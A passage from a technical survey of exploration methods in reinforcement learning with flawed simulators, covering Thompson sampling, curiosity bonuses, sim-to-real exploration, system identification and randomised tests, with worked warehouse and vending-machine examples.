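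Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, replaces the upper bound with a random draw. The learner assigns a probability to each candidate model, draws one with that probability, follows its best policy for a while, and then updates the probabilities. If the three warehouse models start out equally likely and the first ramp trip fails, their probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The two models that recommend the ramp now have a combined probability of 1/2, so the robot takes the ramp on the next trip with probability 1/2. Corridor trips don't change these probabilities, so they don't make the robot less likely to try the ramp again. The standard guarantees for this method are averages over systems drawn from the starting probabilities. If the true model starts with probability zero, it stays at zero however much data the robot collects.

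### Every reachable error, or only those that matter

All these methods leave some errors uncorrected by design. Suppose the warehouse also has a lift, and its speed limits any trip to 3 points at most. A robot that uses confidence bounds and is given this limit never tries the lift, so the simulator's value for it can stay wrong forever without causing any regret. E³ can likewise reach a nearly optimal policy without completing its model. How much R-max explores depends on how tight its maximum is. If the operator enters only the general limit of 20 points, the robot will test the lift as thoroughly as the ramp.

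An operator who plans to reuse the simulator for other tasks needs reward-free exploration, in which the learner first collects data without any reward function. Afterwards, the operator can name any reward function, and a planner must find a nearly optimal policy for it from the same data. One method is to treat each state in turn as the goal, learn policies that reach it as often as possible, and then gather data by running a mixture of these policies with varied actions at the end. The learner can skip states that every policy has only a tiny chance of reaching, because errors there can't change any policy's value by much.

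This wider coverage requires more data. For a single known reward function, the learner needs only one number for each state-action pair, the expected value of what follows. For any reward function, it needs the probabilities of all the possible next states. In the worst case, the number of runs therefore grows with S²·A instead of S·A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states, that can be about 100 times as many runs. In the warehouse, the extra data would keep management from wrongly hiring the forklift if the corridor closed.

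### Prediction error and unlearnable noise

Counting tries works only if the system returns to the same states. A robot with a camera rarely records the same image twice, so designers of neural world models give the agent an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for visiting states where the model seems to have too little data.

The simplest exploration bonus is the model's prediction error, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Its weakness is that some things are unpredictable however much data the agent has. If a television in the room shows random static, every frame produces a large error, and the agent keeps watching it indefinitely. Schmidhuber also proposed that year to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in error after the model has trained on an observation. Static produces no lasting progress, but the fall after a single observation is a very noisy measure of progress.

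*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from the model's total improvement over training. The improvement on a transition is its error at the time of the visit minus the error that remains at the end of training. To get the best final model, an agent should therefore visit transitions where the current error most exceeds the final error. The final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the error that remains just after each update. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's prediction.

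The test used a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. No model can get its average error in the right half below about 7.07. The agent starts on the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The experimenters then measure the model's error on the learnable left half. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

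| What the agent seeks | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Large prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar patterns | 6.84 |
| Cells with few visits | 5.59 |
| Learning progress after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions | 2.22 |
| Current error minus the critic's prediction | 1.86 |
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The two rows on unfamiliarity use random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another with fixed random weights and does so poorly on inputs it has rarely seen. The agent that sought large errors spent almost all its time among the random patterns. The critic's estimate for those patterns came within 5 percent of the true noise level after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, its agent spent 71 percent of the time in the learnable half, compared with 43 percent for random actions.

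Random actions beat four of the five established bonuses, largely because the grid has no obstacles and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Even a random walk soon covers this grid, which would not happen in a long chain. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain, because an even spread of visits should put half of them in the learnable half. The agent may have failed to learn a good policy from that bonus. Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested the critic in larger environments.

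### Disagreement and information gain

The agent can calculate prediction error only after it has seen the outcome. To choose among states it has never visited, it needs a signal that is available beforehand, most commonly ensemble disagreement. The operator trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and sends the agent where their predictions differ most. This avoids the television problem, because with enough data all the networks predict the same average for the static.

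The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. If the drone company from the earlier example fits five straight lines to different samples of its fields of sizes 2 and 3, all five will be close to 5x − 6 and underrate a field of size 5 by about 6 points. Disagreement measures how much the fit varies with the sample or the starting weights, so it doesn't detect errors caused by an assumption the models share. Neural networks rely on weaker assumptions than straight-line fits do, but members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture, inputs and gaps in their data.

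Information gain, a more principled signal, measures how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. It is usually calculated as the average divergence between the agent's probabilities before and after the observation. With three equally likely models of the warehouse, a ramp trip yields 0.13 bits on average. A corridor trip's outcome is just as hard to predict, but the trip yields no information because all three models assign the same probabilities to its outcomes. Information gain therefore excludes noise automatically, but it includes only uncertainty that the agent's set of models can represent.

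Exploration can also reduce uncertainty about something other than the world model. In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot chose movements partly by information gain in a room where several walls looked alike. It reached its goal in 75 percent of 36 trials. Its exploration reduced uncertainty about its own position but didn't correct its world model, which came from 30,000 steps of earlier driving by a human operator.

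### Checking a world model from outside

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, argue that uncertainty and disagreement inherit the world model's weaknesses. These signals are fairly reliable where the model has plenty of data and least reliable where the agent needs them most. Their alternative uses knowledge that the world model doesn't have.

1. A generator trained on videos proposes several plausible future states. The videos don't need to record which actions the robot took, so they are much easier to obtain than robot data.
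2. An inverse model works out which action would lead from the current state to each proposed state.
3. The world model predicts the result of each of these actions.
4. The robot carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state.

The method depends on the inverse model being more reliable than the world model. Liu and colleagues expect this because an inverse model can ignore most of the scene. A robot arm's movement reveals the command it received, whatever else is on the table, while the world model has to predict the whole scene. They prove a version of this for linear systems. With 100 state variables, 4 action variables and an inverse model that needs only 5 of the state variables, the size of the problem alone favours the inverse model by a factor of at least 260. Noise in the surroundings increases the advantage, and ambiguity about which action caused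 a change reduces it.

In a simple grid-world test, a world model first trained on 200 labelled transitions, and each method then chose 100 more per round. After the second round, the proposed method and an idealised rival that chose transitions by the model's true error had the two lowest prediction errors. Selecting by learning progress picked too many transitions that the model already predicted well, and selecting by uncertainty started slowly. On simulated robot arms, the proposed method reportedly needed about half as much data as the alternatives and improved the resulting policies by about 22 percent.

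In these experiments, though, the methods selected data from pools that other policies had already collected. The results show that the method can identify useful data, but not that a robot could reach the states where such data could be collected, which is the difficulty in the chain. The generator also proposes only the kinds of states that its videos contain. If neither the videos nor the robot's records show what happens on the ramp, the method has no information that would direct the robot there.

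### When the model lacks the right variable

Methods based on counts, bounds or ensembles all work with a fixed list of variables. If the simulator omits a variable that affects the outcome, repeated visits to a state produce a stable average, but that average mixes different situations. R-max would mark the state as known and stop exploring it.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, treat mixed outcomes as a sign that a variable is missing. Their system plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a Python program that serves as the world model and revises it whenever a prediction fails. The system also tallies the effects of each action on each type of object. The games are deterministic, so if the same action has different effects on the same type of object, the description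 of the situation must be leaving something out.

For instance, the command to move right might shift the player six times and do nothing four times. The system scores the uncertainty of such a record as

1 − (count of the most common effect) / (number of observations + 1)

which is 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. It then looks for a property that separates the two effects. If the player always moved when the next cell was open and never when it held a wall, splitting the record by that property lowers the scores to 0.14 and 0.20. The agent can now treat the action as understood and spend its moves on actions that still have mixed effects or few trials.

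Across the 25 public games, the full system scored 78.4 percent on the benchmark's measure of efficiency relative to human players and completed 20 games. Without the counts and the exploration they guide, it scored 58.2 percent and completed 12. Most of the difference came from games in which the reduced system never discovered a mechanism it needed and repeated familiar moves instead. Courtis and colleagues also tried replacing the counts with random exploration, which provided too little useful evidence and often disrupted plans that would have worked.

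Planning for reward would not have filled all of these gaps. If a plan fails, the agent learns that its program is wrong, but it can't plan to press a button if the program doesn't represent buttons. An optimistic value doesn't help with an action whose effects the model can't represent.

The method would need major changes for systems with random outcomes, because chance also produces mixed records. In the vending-machine fleet, daily sales at the same stock level vary with both chance and the unrecorded demand variable, and the counts alone can't separate the two. Mixed records also appear only after the agent has met both situations. A player that has moved right ten times through open space has a score of 0.09, and that record contains no evidence that walls matter. OPINE-World partly makes up for this by listing situations the agent has observed but not yet tested, so a visible wall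 can become a target, but it can't list an object that has never come into view.

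## Using the flawed simulator to plan real-world exploration

To test a distant state, a robot first has to get there, and often the operator can only use the simulator to plan the route. If the simulator is wrong somewhere along the way, the robot may never reach the state whose prediction needs checking. E³ avoids this problem by planning only through states for which it already has enough real data, but this means it makes no use of the simulator, even if the simulator was roughly right from the start.

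A flawed simulator can still guide real-world exploration, because exploring usually takes less precision than doing the task. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has to hit a ball of unknown mass to a particular place. A policy trained with the wrong mass will hit the ball too hard or too softly. But almost any contact reveals the mass, and the robot can plan a contact without knowing it.

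### A combination lock

Wagenmaker and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea and tested the idea on a real robot arm. Their basic example is a combination lock, a chain of steps in which one wrong action spoils the whole run. A robot must choose "continue" at all H steps for a chance to win 1 point. At any step before the last, it can instead leave with a guaranteed reward of about half a point. The simulator is accurate except at the last step, where continuing wins the point a quarter of the time in the simulator but three quarters of the time in reality.

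The policy that is best in the simulator leaves immediately and earns exactly what the simulator predicted. It earns about 0.25 points less per run than the policy that is best in the real world. The simulator has the same pessimistic error as in the warehouse, but here the error lies at the end of a long series of actions.

Random noise doesn't help, for the reason that it fails in any long chain. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove two lower bounds with locks of this kind. A learner that has no simulator and mixes random actions into its current best policy can need a number of runs that grows as 2^(H/2). If it mixes them into the simulator's best policy instead, the number can grow as 2^H. For the second case, their proof gives an explicit minimum when a share ζ of the actions is random:

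(5/6) · (2/ζ)^(H−1) runs

With 20 steps, this comes to about 437,000 runs if every action is random and about 4 × 10²⁴ if one action in ten is random. Mostly following the simulator's best policy makes success rarer than acting entirely at random, because that policy leaves at every step unless a random action replaces its choice.

### Exploratory policies from the simulator

The proposed remedy is to transfer policies that explore well in the simulator instead of the policy with the highest simulated reward. The proof that this works assumes that the total variation distance between the real and simulated transition probabilities is at most ε_sim at every state-action pair and every step. The operator doesn't have to know the value of ε_sim.

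The proof also assumes that both systems are *low-rank*. In a low-rank system, each state-action pair has a list of d numbers, called its features, and the probability of moving to any next state is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights depend only on the next state and the step. Two pairs with the same features therefore have the same next-state probabilities, so data from one apply to the other. A small table of states is also low-rank, with one feature for each pair. The operator knows the simulator's features but not the real system's, which may differ.

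The further technical assumptions are that the operator knows the rewards, that the simulator's policies can reach every combination of its features, and that the operator has a set of candidate value functions rich enough for planning backwards in either system. The method has four steps.

1. For each step h, train a set of policies in the simulator that together cover every combination of features at that step.
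2. Spend half of the T available real runs on exploration. In each run, pick a step h at random, follow one of its exploratory policies up to that step, and act at random from then on.
3. Estimate the value of each action from the real data, working backwards from the last step, and compute the policy that these values recommend.
4. Run this policy and the simulator's best policy T/4 times each, and keep the one that earns more.

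The method uses the real data to estimate values directly and never recalibrates the simulator. The operator gets a better policy, but the simulator's errors remain unless someone also uses the data to refit it.

Let A be the number of actions, and let λ measure how well some policy can cover the hardest combination of features to reach in the simulator. The theorem requires that

ε_sim ≤ λ / (64 · d · H · A³)

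If this holds, the method very probably finds a policy with regret of at most ε after a number of runs of the order of

d² · H¹⁶ / ε⁸

multiplied by a logarithmic factor that depends on the number of candidate value functions. The number of runs is polynomial in the horizon, where the two noise-based methods can need exponentially many. The condition on the simulator also doesn't involve ε, so an operator who wants to halve the regret needs more real runs but not a better simulator. By comparison, the simulation lemma's limit on the regret of the simulator's best policy, here 2 · H² · ε_sim, doesn't improve with more real runs.

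### Why the random actions are needed

The exploratory policies need added random actions even though they already cover all the simulator's features, because two systems can have similar transition probabilities but different features. Suppose the warehouse has a corridor and three ramps, A, B and C, and every trip either succeeds or fails. In the simulator, trips up each ramp succeed half the time. The three ramps have the same features, so trips through the corridor and up ramp A cover all the simulator's features. In reality, trips up one of the other two ramps succeed 60 percent of the time.

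However often the robot uses the corridor and ramp A, its data contain no information about which of B and C is better, so an operator who picks one of them may pick the wrong one. Wagenmaker and colleagues' Proposition 5 generalises this example. For any ε_sim up to one half, they construct a simulator and two possible real systems in which an exploratory policy covers the simulator's features well, yet no amount of data from that policy removes a worst-case regret of ε_sim. Random actions would eventually try ramps B and C.

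Random actions are practical here because they have to match a good policy for only a few steps. The exploratory policies cover all the simulator's features, so a group of states that they rarely reach must be hard to reach from every state-action pair in the simulator. The uniform bound implies that the group is hard to reach in reality too. Suppose the chance of moving into one of these states is at most one in ten from anywhere. Any policy then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of making three such moves in a row, so random actions need to match a good policy for only about three steps. With two actions to choose from, they do so in one of eight attempts on average.

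### The size of the guaranteed gain

The condition on the simulator is very strict. In the lock used for the proof, d is 4, A is 2 and λ is 1/4, so ε_sim can be at most 1/(8,192 · H). When H is 20 steps, every simulated transition probability must be accurate to within about 0.000006.

A simulator that accurate leaves little to gain. Let R be the highest total reward that any run can earn. A version of the simulation lemma in the same paper limits the regret of the simulator's best policy to 2 · H · R · ε_sim, and substituting the theorem's condition turns this into

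R · λ / (32 · d · A³)

Since λ can't exceed 1/d, this is at most R/1,024 with two actions and two features, and less with more of either. So wherever the theorem applies, the policy that ignores exploration falls short of the best policy by at most about a thousandth of the maximum reward. The theorem shows that a learner can close that gap in polynomial time, which is a theoretical separation from the noise-based methods, but it doesn't cover simulators whose best policy fails outright.

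The polynomial is also too large to be a practical budget. For 20 steps, H¹⁶ alone is about 7 × 10²⁰, far more than the 437,000 runs in the lower bound for purely random actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether such a strict condition is necessary, but their experiments suggest it isn't.

### From the lock to a real puck

They compared exploratory policies with the simulator's best policy in four tasks. In the first three, a second simulator took the place of reality.

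| Task | Difference between simulator and target | Starting from the simulator's best policy | Starting from exploratory policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Last step succeeds 1/4 of the time in one and 3/4 in the other | Failed within the runs allowed | Quickly found the best policy |
| Touching a hanging ball with a simulated arm | Doubled control frequency, different limits on actions | Earned no reward | Learned the task |
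| Hammering a nail with a simulated arm | Nail position and stiffness far outside the training range | Learned slowly | Learned faster and reached a higher success rate |
| Pushing a puck with a real arm | Physics engine and reality | 0 of 6 runs succeeded | 6 of 6 runs succeeded |

The robot experiments used a simpler method than the theorem's. Several policies were trained in the simulator alongside a network that predicted which policy had produced a given state. Each policy earned a bonus for being recognisable, which pushed the policies to visit different states, and also earned some reward for the task itself. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, then learned the task in the target system from the data these policies collected.

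In the ball task, the data were much less useful when the researchers rewarded only diversity and left out the task reward. The data need to cover a good variety of states near a solution, not every state the arm can reach. The researchers also had to screen the policies in the target system first, because most never touched the ball.

In the puck task, a Franka arm had to push a 75 mm wide cylinder from the centre of a surface to its edge. Training 15 exploratory policies took about three hours in simulation, and learning on the real arm took about 90 minutes. The competing method also continued to learn on the real arm, but it collected data with its current policy and settled on a poor solution every time. The exploratory policies moved the puck more often, so their data covered more of the physics that the simulator got wrong. If the two methods were equally good, results this completely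 separated would occur in about one in 460 such comparisons. However, the evidence comes from a single task with only four state dimensions and two action dimensions.

### One large error

A uniform bound poorly describes the simulators that cause the most trouble. If a simulator is exact everywhere except at one unvisited pair, where its probabilities are off by 0.5, ε_sim is 0.5, the same as for a simulator that is this wrong everywhere. The theorem gives no guarantee in either case.

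The lock experiment tests this situation. The simulator's only error is 0.5 at a single state-action pair, about 80,000 times what the theorem would allow in a 20-step version. Exploratory policies still worked because the simulator is exact on the route to that pair. One of them continues at every step, reaches the last step and tries the action that the simulator underrates. An error of any size is easy to find if the simulator models the route to it correctly and the exploratory policies try the action.

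The result is different if the error is on the route. Suppose a chain has 20 states, and the simulator wrongly contains a locked door after the fifth. No policy can get past the door in the simulator, so there are no exploratory policies for the states behind it. (The theorem excludes this case both because ε_sim is 1 and because some features are unreachable.) In reality, the robot goes through the door, but from there it can only act randomly. It must choose correctly 15 more times, which happens on average once in 32,768 attempts.

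The operator can avoid most of this work by refitting the simulator as soon as the door opens. If the simulator is right about the states behind the door, the planner can then compute the rest of the route. If the simulator is wrong there too, the operator has to explore and refit again at each new obstacle, much as E³ extends its set of known states. Wagenmaker and colleagues' method collects all its exploratory data before learning from any of it, so it can't correct the simulator along the way.

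### Motions that reveal physical parameters

ASID, by Memmel and colleagues, does recalibrate the simulator. It is for simulators that have the right equations but a few unknown parameters, such as mass, friction or the position of a hinge. SimOpt, described earlier, fits such parameters to whatever motions its task policy produces, while ASID trains a separate policy solely to reveal the parameters.

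The policy's training objective is the *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how strongly the probability of the data depends on the parameters. A theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound says that the expected squared error of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than the inverse of this information. With one parameter θ and random disturbances of variance σ², the information in a run is

(1/σ²) · expected sum over all steps of (change in predicted next state per unit change in θ)²

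The robot should therefore seek states where a small change in the parameter would greatly change what happens next. In the earlier drag example, the simulator predicts a drag of θ times the speed, so a change in θ has three times as much effect at speed 3 as at speed 1. One measurement at speed 3 narrows the estimate of θ as much as nine measurements at speed 1.

The most informative exploration policy depends on the true parameters, which the exploration is supposed to find. ASID therefore trains the policy to be informative on average over a range of plausible values. The robot runs it, the operator fits the parameters to the recorded data, and a planner computes the task policy in the refitted simulator. Memmel and colleagues applied this to manipulating a ball, moving a laptop's hinged lid, balancing a rod and playing shuffleboard. They report that one real episode was typically enough.

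*SPI-Active* applies a similar idea to legged robots. Informative motions are harder to plan for these robots because they also have to stay upright. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) compares SPI-Active with the same fitting method without active exploration. Active exploration lowered the simulator's prediction errors by 4 to 23 percent. On the real robot, it lowered the task error by 20 to 42 percent in the four tasks that both versions attempted. The version without active exploration did especially poorly when the robot had to hold a commanded body angle, probably because its data contained too little of the motion that reveals the relevant parameters.

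Both methods need equations of the right form. The information formula measures how precisely the data determine a parameter, not whether any value of the parameter is right. If the real drag is the square of the speed, the formula still selects speed 3, and a simulator fitted there predicts three times the true drag at speed 1. Data from ordinary driving would have been more useful for a vehicle that normally travels at speed 1.

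In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) tested ASID as one of the baselines on real tasks such as hammering a nail with variable friction. They attribute its poor performance to contact physics that no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces. Two of them had also worked on ASID, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the result.

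### Simulated values as a guide

Yin and colleagues' own method keeps the simulated value function, V_sim, without trying to repair the simulator's physics. V_sim gives the total reward that the simulator predicts from each state onwards. For hammering, this value rises as the hammer approaches the nail and as the nail goes in. The researchers expect this ordering of states to remain useful even if the simulator is wrong about the forces needed to move between them.

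On the real robot, the learner looks for short sequences of H actions that maximise

rewards over the next H steps + γᴴ · V_sim(state reached after H steps)

The simulator supplies the direction, and real data show which actions move the robot that way. When H is 1, the robot only tries to reach a better state at every step. As H grows, the search relies more on real rewards and less on the simulator, but it becomes harder.

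The supporting theorem requires V_sim to be *improvable*, meaning that in every state some real action satisfies

reward now + γ · expected V_sim(next state) ≥ V_sim(this state)

When H is 1, a robot that always takes the best action by this measure earns at least V_sim in reality, because the inequality applies again at every later step. If V_sim is never more than ε away from the best attainable value, the robot's regret is at most ε. An earlier bound that didn't use this condition was larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γᴴ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and H is 1. Yin and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable when the robot can produce the simulated motions with different actions. For example, a pendulum with friction that the simulator omits can follow the simulated path if the motor pushes a little harder.

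The condition also limits the theorem to simulators whose values are never too optimistic. Since the robot can earn at least V_sim from every state, V_sim can't exceed the best real value anywhere. Even when the condition holds, the method can miss a better course of action altogether. Suppose a warehouse trip takes two steps, first to the entrance of a route and then along it. The simulated value is 8 at the corridor's entrance and 5 at the foot of the ramp, where the real value is 10. V_sim is improvable, since the robot can earn at least 8 and 5 from these states in reality. With H equal to 1, the robot takes the corridor every time and never tests the ramp. It loses 2 points per trip, which is within the theorem's limit of 5. The method helps a robot carry out the simulator's plan under real physics, but it gives the robot no reason to try a plan whose value the simulator underestimates.

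In the experiments, a Franka arm had to hammer a nail, insert a table leg into a hole, and push a puck, a towel and a soft ball. The simulator produced good plans, but policies taken straight from it executed them badly in all five tasks. After real-world training, success rates reached 100 percent for hammering and pushing within an hour (at most 18,000 actions at five commands a second) and 70 percent for insertion within two hours. Methods that used the simulator only to initialise learning were slower, and their performance often fell sharply at first as new data overwrote what they had learned in simulation. Yin and colleagues say their method needed up to ten times fewer real samples than standard alternatives, although tuning every method for the real robot took a lot of time.

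### Restarting the simulator from real states

A simulated run becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If a simulator has a 1 percent chance of departing from reality at each step, a 100-step run has only a 37 percent chance of matching reality throughout. A run that starts from a recorded real state and simulates only the last 20 steps has an 82 percent chance. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *State Revisit and Re-explore*, use this in SR2, a method that repeatedly resets the simulator to states from a fixed set of real recordings and explores from there.

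SR2 picks a recorded state at random, and a small learned policy decides whether to restart the simulator from that state or from the usual starting point. The task policy trains on both the recordings and the simulated runs, giving less weight to simulated transitions that look unrealistic. Chen, Xie and colleagues state that exploring an inaccurate simulator from the start can require exponentially many samples, and that well-chosen restarts reduce this to a polynomial number. The polynomial bound depends on an "appropriate choice" of restart rule and, in effect, on the recordings already containing states near the valuable ones.

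The researchers tested the method on an 8 kg robot with wheels on its legs, which had to balance on the spot, using a million recorded real steps. The policy trained with SR2 kept its balance for the whole trial, while policies from two competing methods became unstable after about 15 and 5 seconds. In simulated benchmarks, SR2 matched or beat its competitors on 20 of 23 tasks, but some of its largest gains came from longer training. On one group of running tasks, it averaged 5,677 points after a million steps, barely more than the 5,579 for the method it builds on, and reached 8,410 only after three million. In the two tasks where the researchers separated the effects, random restarts alone provided 84 and 70 percent of the improvement, and the learned restart policy provided the rest.

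The operator can apply SR2 to existing recordings without any risk to the robot, but relying on those recordings limits what SR2 can correct. If they come only from corridor trips, the simulator can restart anywhere in the corridor and send the robot up the ramp from the junction, but every simulated trip up the ramp will still earn 5 points.

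## What exploration costs and when it is worth it

No amount of simulation will tell the operator what the ramp is really worth, but a real trip loses points if the simulator is right. Suppose the operator believes that the ramp is worth either 5 points a trip, as in the simulator, or 10, and that one trip is enough to find out which. If it is worth 5, the trial earns 3 points less than a corridor trip. If it is worth 10, the trial and every later trip earn 2 points more. With N trips still to make and a probability p that the ramp is worth 10, the trial pays on average when

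2N · p > 3 · (1 − p), which means p > 3 / (2N + 3)

With 100 trips left, the threshold is 3/203, or about 1.5 percent, so an operator who is 98 percent sure the simulator is right should still test the ramp. The table shows how the threshold changes in other situations.

| Situation | Loss if the ramp is bad | Gain if the ramp is good | Probability of a good ramp needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip left | 3 | 2 | 60% |
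| 10 trips left | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| 100 trips left | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 100 trips left, 20 trips needed to judge the ramp | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| 100 trips left, a bad ramp destroys the robot | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 50 robots with 100 trips each, a bad ramp destroys the one that tries it | 800 | 9,902 | 7.5% |

A short horizon raises the threshold because the robot has little time to use what it learns. If a bad ramp destroys the robot, the operator loses 8 points on every remaining trip. In that case the threshold stays at 80 percent however long the horizon is, because the loss grows with the number of trips as fast as the gain does. A fleet lowers the threshold if one robot takes the risk and all of them can use the result.

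The calculation covers only one untested action. A warehouse with 40 untested routes might lose 120 points by trying each once, and would still use only the best one afterwards.

### The price of detecting a change

If the simulator is right, every exploratory trial is a loss. Parikh and colleagues prove the general version in their Theorem 1. When the simulator describes the present system correctly, no strategy does better on average than the simulator's best policy, however it uses incoming data. This follows because that policy is by definition the best one for a system identical to the simulator. Exploration can therefore help only if the simulator was wrong from the start or the system has changed since.

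The operator doesn't know whether this has happened, and finding out has a minimum price. Consider two warehouses that differ only in the ramp, which is worth 5 points in the unchanged one and 10 in the changed one. Their records are identical until the robot takes the ramp. An alarm that goes off more often in the changed warehouse can owe the difference only to ramp trips, so the difference can't exceed the probability that the robot takes the ramp at least once. In the unchanged warehouse, each of those trips costs 3 points. Theorem 6 combines these two facts:

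expected loss if nothing has changed ≥ c · (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

Here c is the smallest loss that one departure into the possibly changed part of the system can cause. For an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent, the operator must accept an expected loss of at least 3 · 0.75 = 2.25 points. The actual expected loss is usually higher, because the bound would hold even if one trip revealed the ramp's value exactly.

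Limiting the expected loss from exploration therefore also limits the chance of detecting a change. If the operator allows an expected loss of 0.1 points at each of ten reviews, the robot can make at most a third of a ramp trip on average over the whole period. An alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate then detects the change at most 38 percent of the time.

The operator has to compute such a budget in the simulator, which may be wrong about the action being tested. In the simulator, a ramp trip loses 8 − 5 = 3 points. If the ramp has fallen into disrepair and is worth only 1 point, the trip actually loses 7. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss stays within the budget plus a term proportional to the simulator's error at the tested pairs. The budget is therefore reliable when nothing has changed, but it doesn't protect the operator from an action that has become much worse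 than the simulator predicts.

### When a test improves on recalibration

For an operator who already recalibrates from on-policy data, the net benefit of a test is the reward that its data add later, minus the reward lost while running it. Theorem 5 gives this formula for simulators like the kiosk's, where an unrecorded mix of quiet, normal and busy days determines every option's average takings.

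A test adds nothing if the same policy is best under every mix that fits the records and the mix has stopped changing. A test is valuable when the records leave the mix undetermined and recalibration has converged on an inferior option. Suppose the 50 kiosks in a chain share one mix and all open one counter on weekdays. The mix may have moved from 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 without affecting the recorded averages. Evening opening would earn 0.2 points a day less than one counter under the old mix and 1.6 points more under the new one.

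The chain tries evening opening at ten kiosks for 20 weekdays. If nothing has changed, it loses 10 · 20 · 0.2 = 40 points. If the mix has moved, the results show this for the whole chain, because they include the evening data missing from the records. With 200 weekdays left, the 50 kiosks together gain nearly 16,000 points, most of it at kiosks that took no part in the test. The theorem's lower bound has the same form. It is the number of units times the remaining periods times the advantage per period, minus a constant for each unit.

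A test can also help even when the records determine the mix, if the mix keeps changing. After 1,000 days under one mix and 100 under another, recent days make up only 9 percent of the record, so a fit that weights all days equally is slow to reflect the change. A test whose results carry extra weight can make the switch happen sooner, gaining roughly the daily advantage times the number of days saved. An operator might also shorten the delay without a test by giving old data less weight, but the theorem doesn't cover this option.

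### Exploring everywhere or on a sample

Confidence-bound methods and posterior sampling can change any unit's actions at any time, whereas a randomised test is limited to a sample of units and a fixed period. The test's operator can therefore simulate the loss in advance and knows which units it will affect.

The two approaches also differ in how the operator can use the results. Suppose a retailer wants to know what a larger order would earn across its stores. It would earn 10 points at half of them and 6 at the other half, an average of 8. Past sales give some indication of which stores are which, and a learner that favours promising stores places the larger order at 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The average recorded outcome is then

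(0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 6) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 9.2

If the usual order earns 8.5 everywhere, a retailer relying on this figure would switch every store to an order that earns only 8. Parikh and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that the bias equals the covariance between a store's probability of receiving the action and its expected outcome, divided by the average probability. Here the bias is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

The correction divides each outcome by that store's probability of receiving the larger order, then averages over all stores, counting zero for those that didn't receive it. The first group contributes 0.5 · 0.8 · (10/0.8) = 5 and the second 0.5 · 0.2 · (6/0.2) = 3, which add up to the true average of 8. This works only if the learner recorded the probabilities and every store had some chance of receiving the larger order. A confidence-bound method that always takes the option with the highest bound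 fails the second condition, because its probabilities are all zero or one. The correction also makes the estimate noisier, since an outcome with a probability of 0.2 counts five times. In a randomised test, every store in the sample has the same probability, so the plain average is already unbiased for the sample.

### A simulated fleet of vending machines

Parikh and colleagues compared these options on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each day, the operator chooses one of six order quantities for each machine. Demand at a machine is low, medium or high, but the records don't show which.

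Their scenarios form four families of 25, which differ in how widely demand shifts and how much mistakes cost. The shift is either narrow, affecting two corner zones, or broad, affecting all nine zones. Mistakes are cheap when unsold goods stay saleable for four more days, and expensive when the goods keep for only one day and cost more to store and discard. Within a family, the scenarios differ in how fast demand shifts and in how much of the corner zones' shift shows up in the on-policy data.

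Two of the six strategies always follow the simulator's recommendations. One keeps the original policy, and the other regularly refits the demand mix to on-policy data. Two explore continuously, one with upper confidence bounds and the other with Thompson sampling. The last two, SEP and SEP-when, run one-day randomised tests within a budget. SEP-when runs a test only if the simulated gain exceeds the test's simulated cost.

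When mistakes carried a small penalty, the original policy already stocked the machines almost to capacity, so no strategy could improve on it much. The best improvements were under 1 percent for narrow shifts and about 3 percent for broad ones. The table shows the change in total reward, relative to the original policy, when mistakes carried a large penalty. The columns for hidden shifts give medians over five speeds, and the last column is for one of the scenarios without a shift.

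| Strategy | Broad hidden shift | Narrow hidden shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised tests (SEP) | +72% | +11% | −1% |
| Recalibration on on-policy data | +51% | +16% | +1% |
| Thompson sampling | +50% | −42% | −95% |
| Upper confidence bounds | +35% | −5% | −26% |

Without a shift, recalibration gained slightly, probably because the original simulator was slightly miscalibrated. Across the same scenarios, upper confidence bounds lost 16 to 30 percent and Thompson sampling lost 87 to 96 percent. The tests lost about 2 percent relative to recalibration at all but the slowest speed, close to the 1.4 to 1.8 percent they lost in simulation.

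By the same calculation as for the ramp, if tests gain 21 points over recalibration after a broad hidden shift and lose 2 otherwise, they are worthwhile when the probability of such a shift exceeds about 9 percent. But SEP's lead was usually smaller. It reached 21 points only when half of the shift occurred in about 23 days. It was 10 points at the next slower speed and at most 5 at the other three. With a lead of 5, the required probability rises to 29 percent. After narrow shifts, tests did worse than recalibration, partly because two of SEP's three tests took place in zones that the shift hadn't reached.

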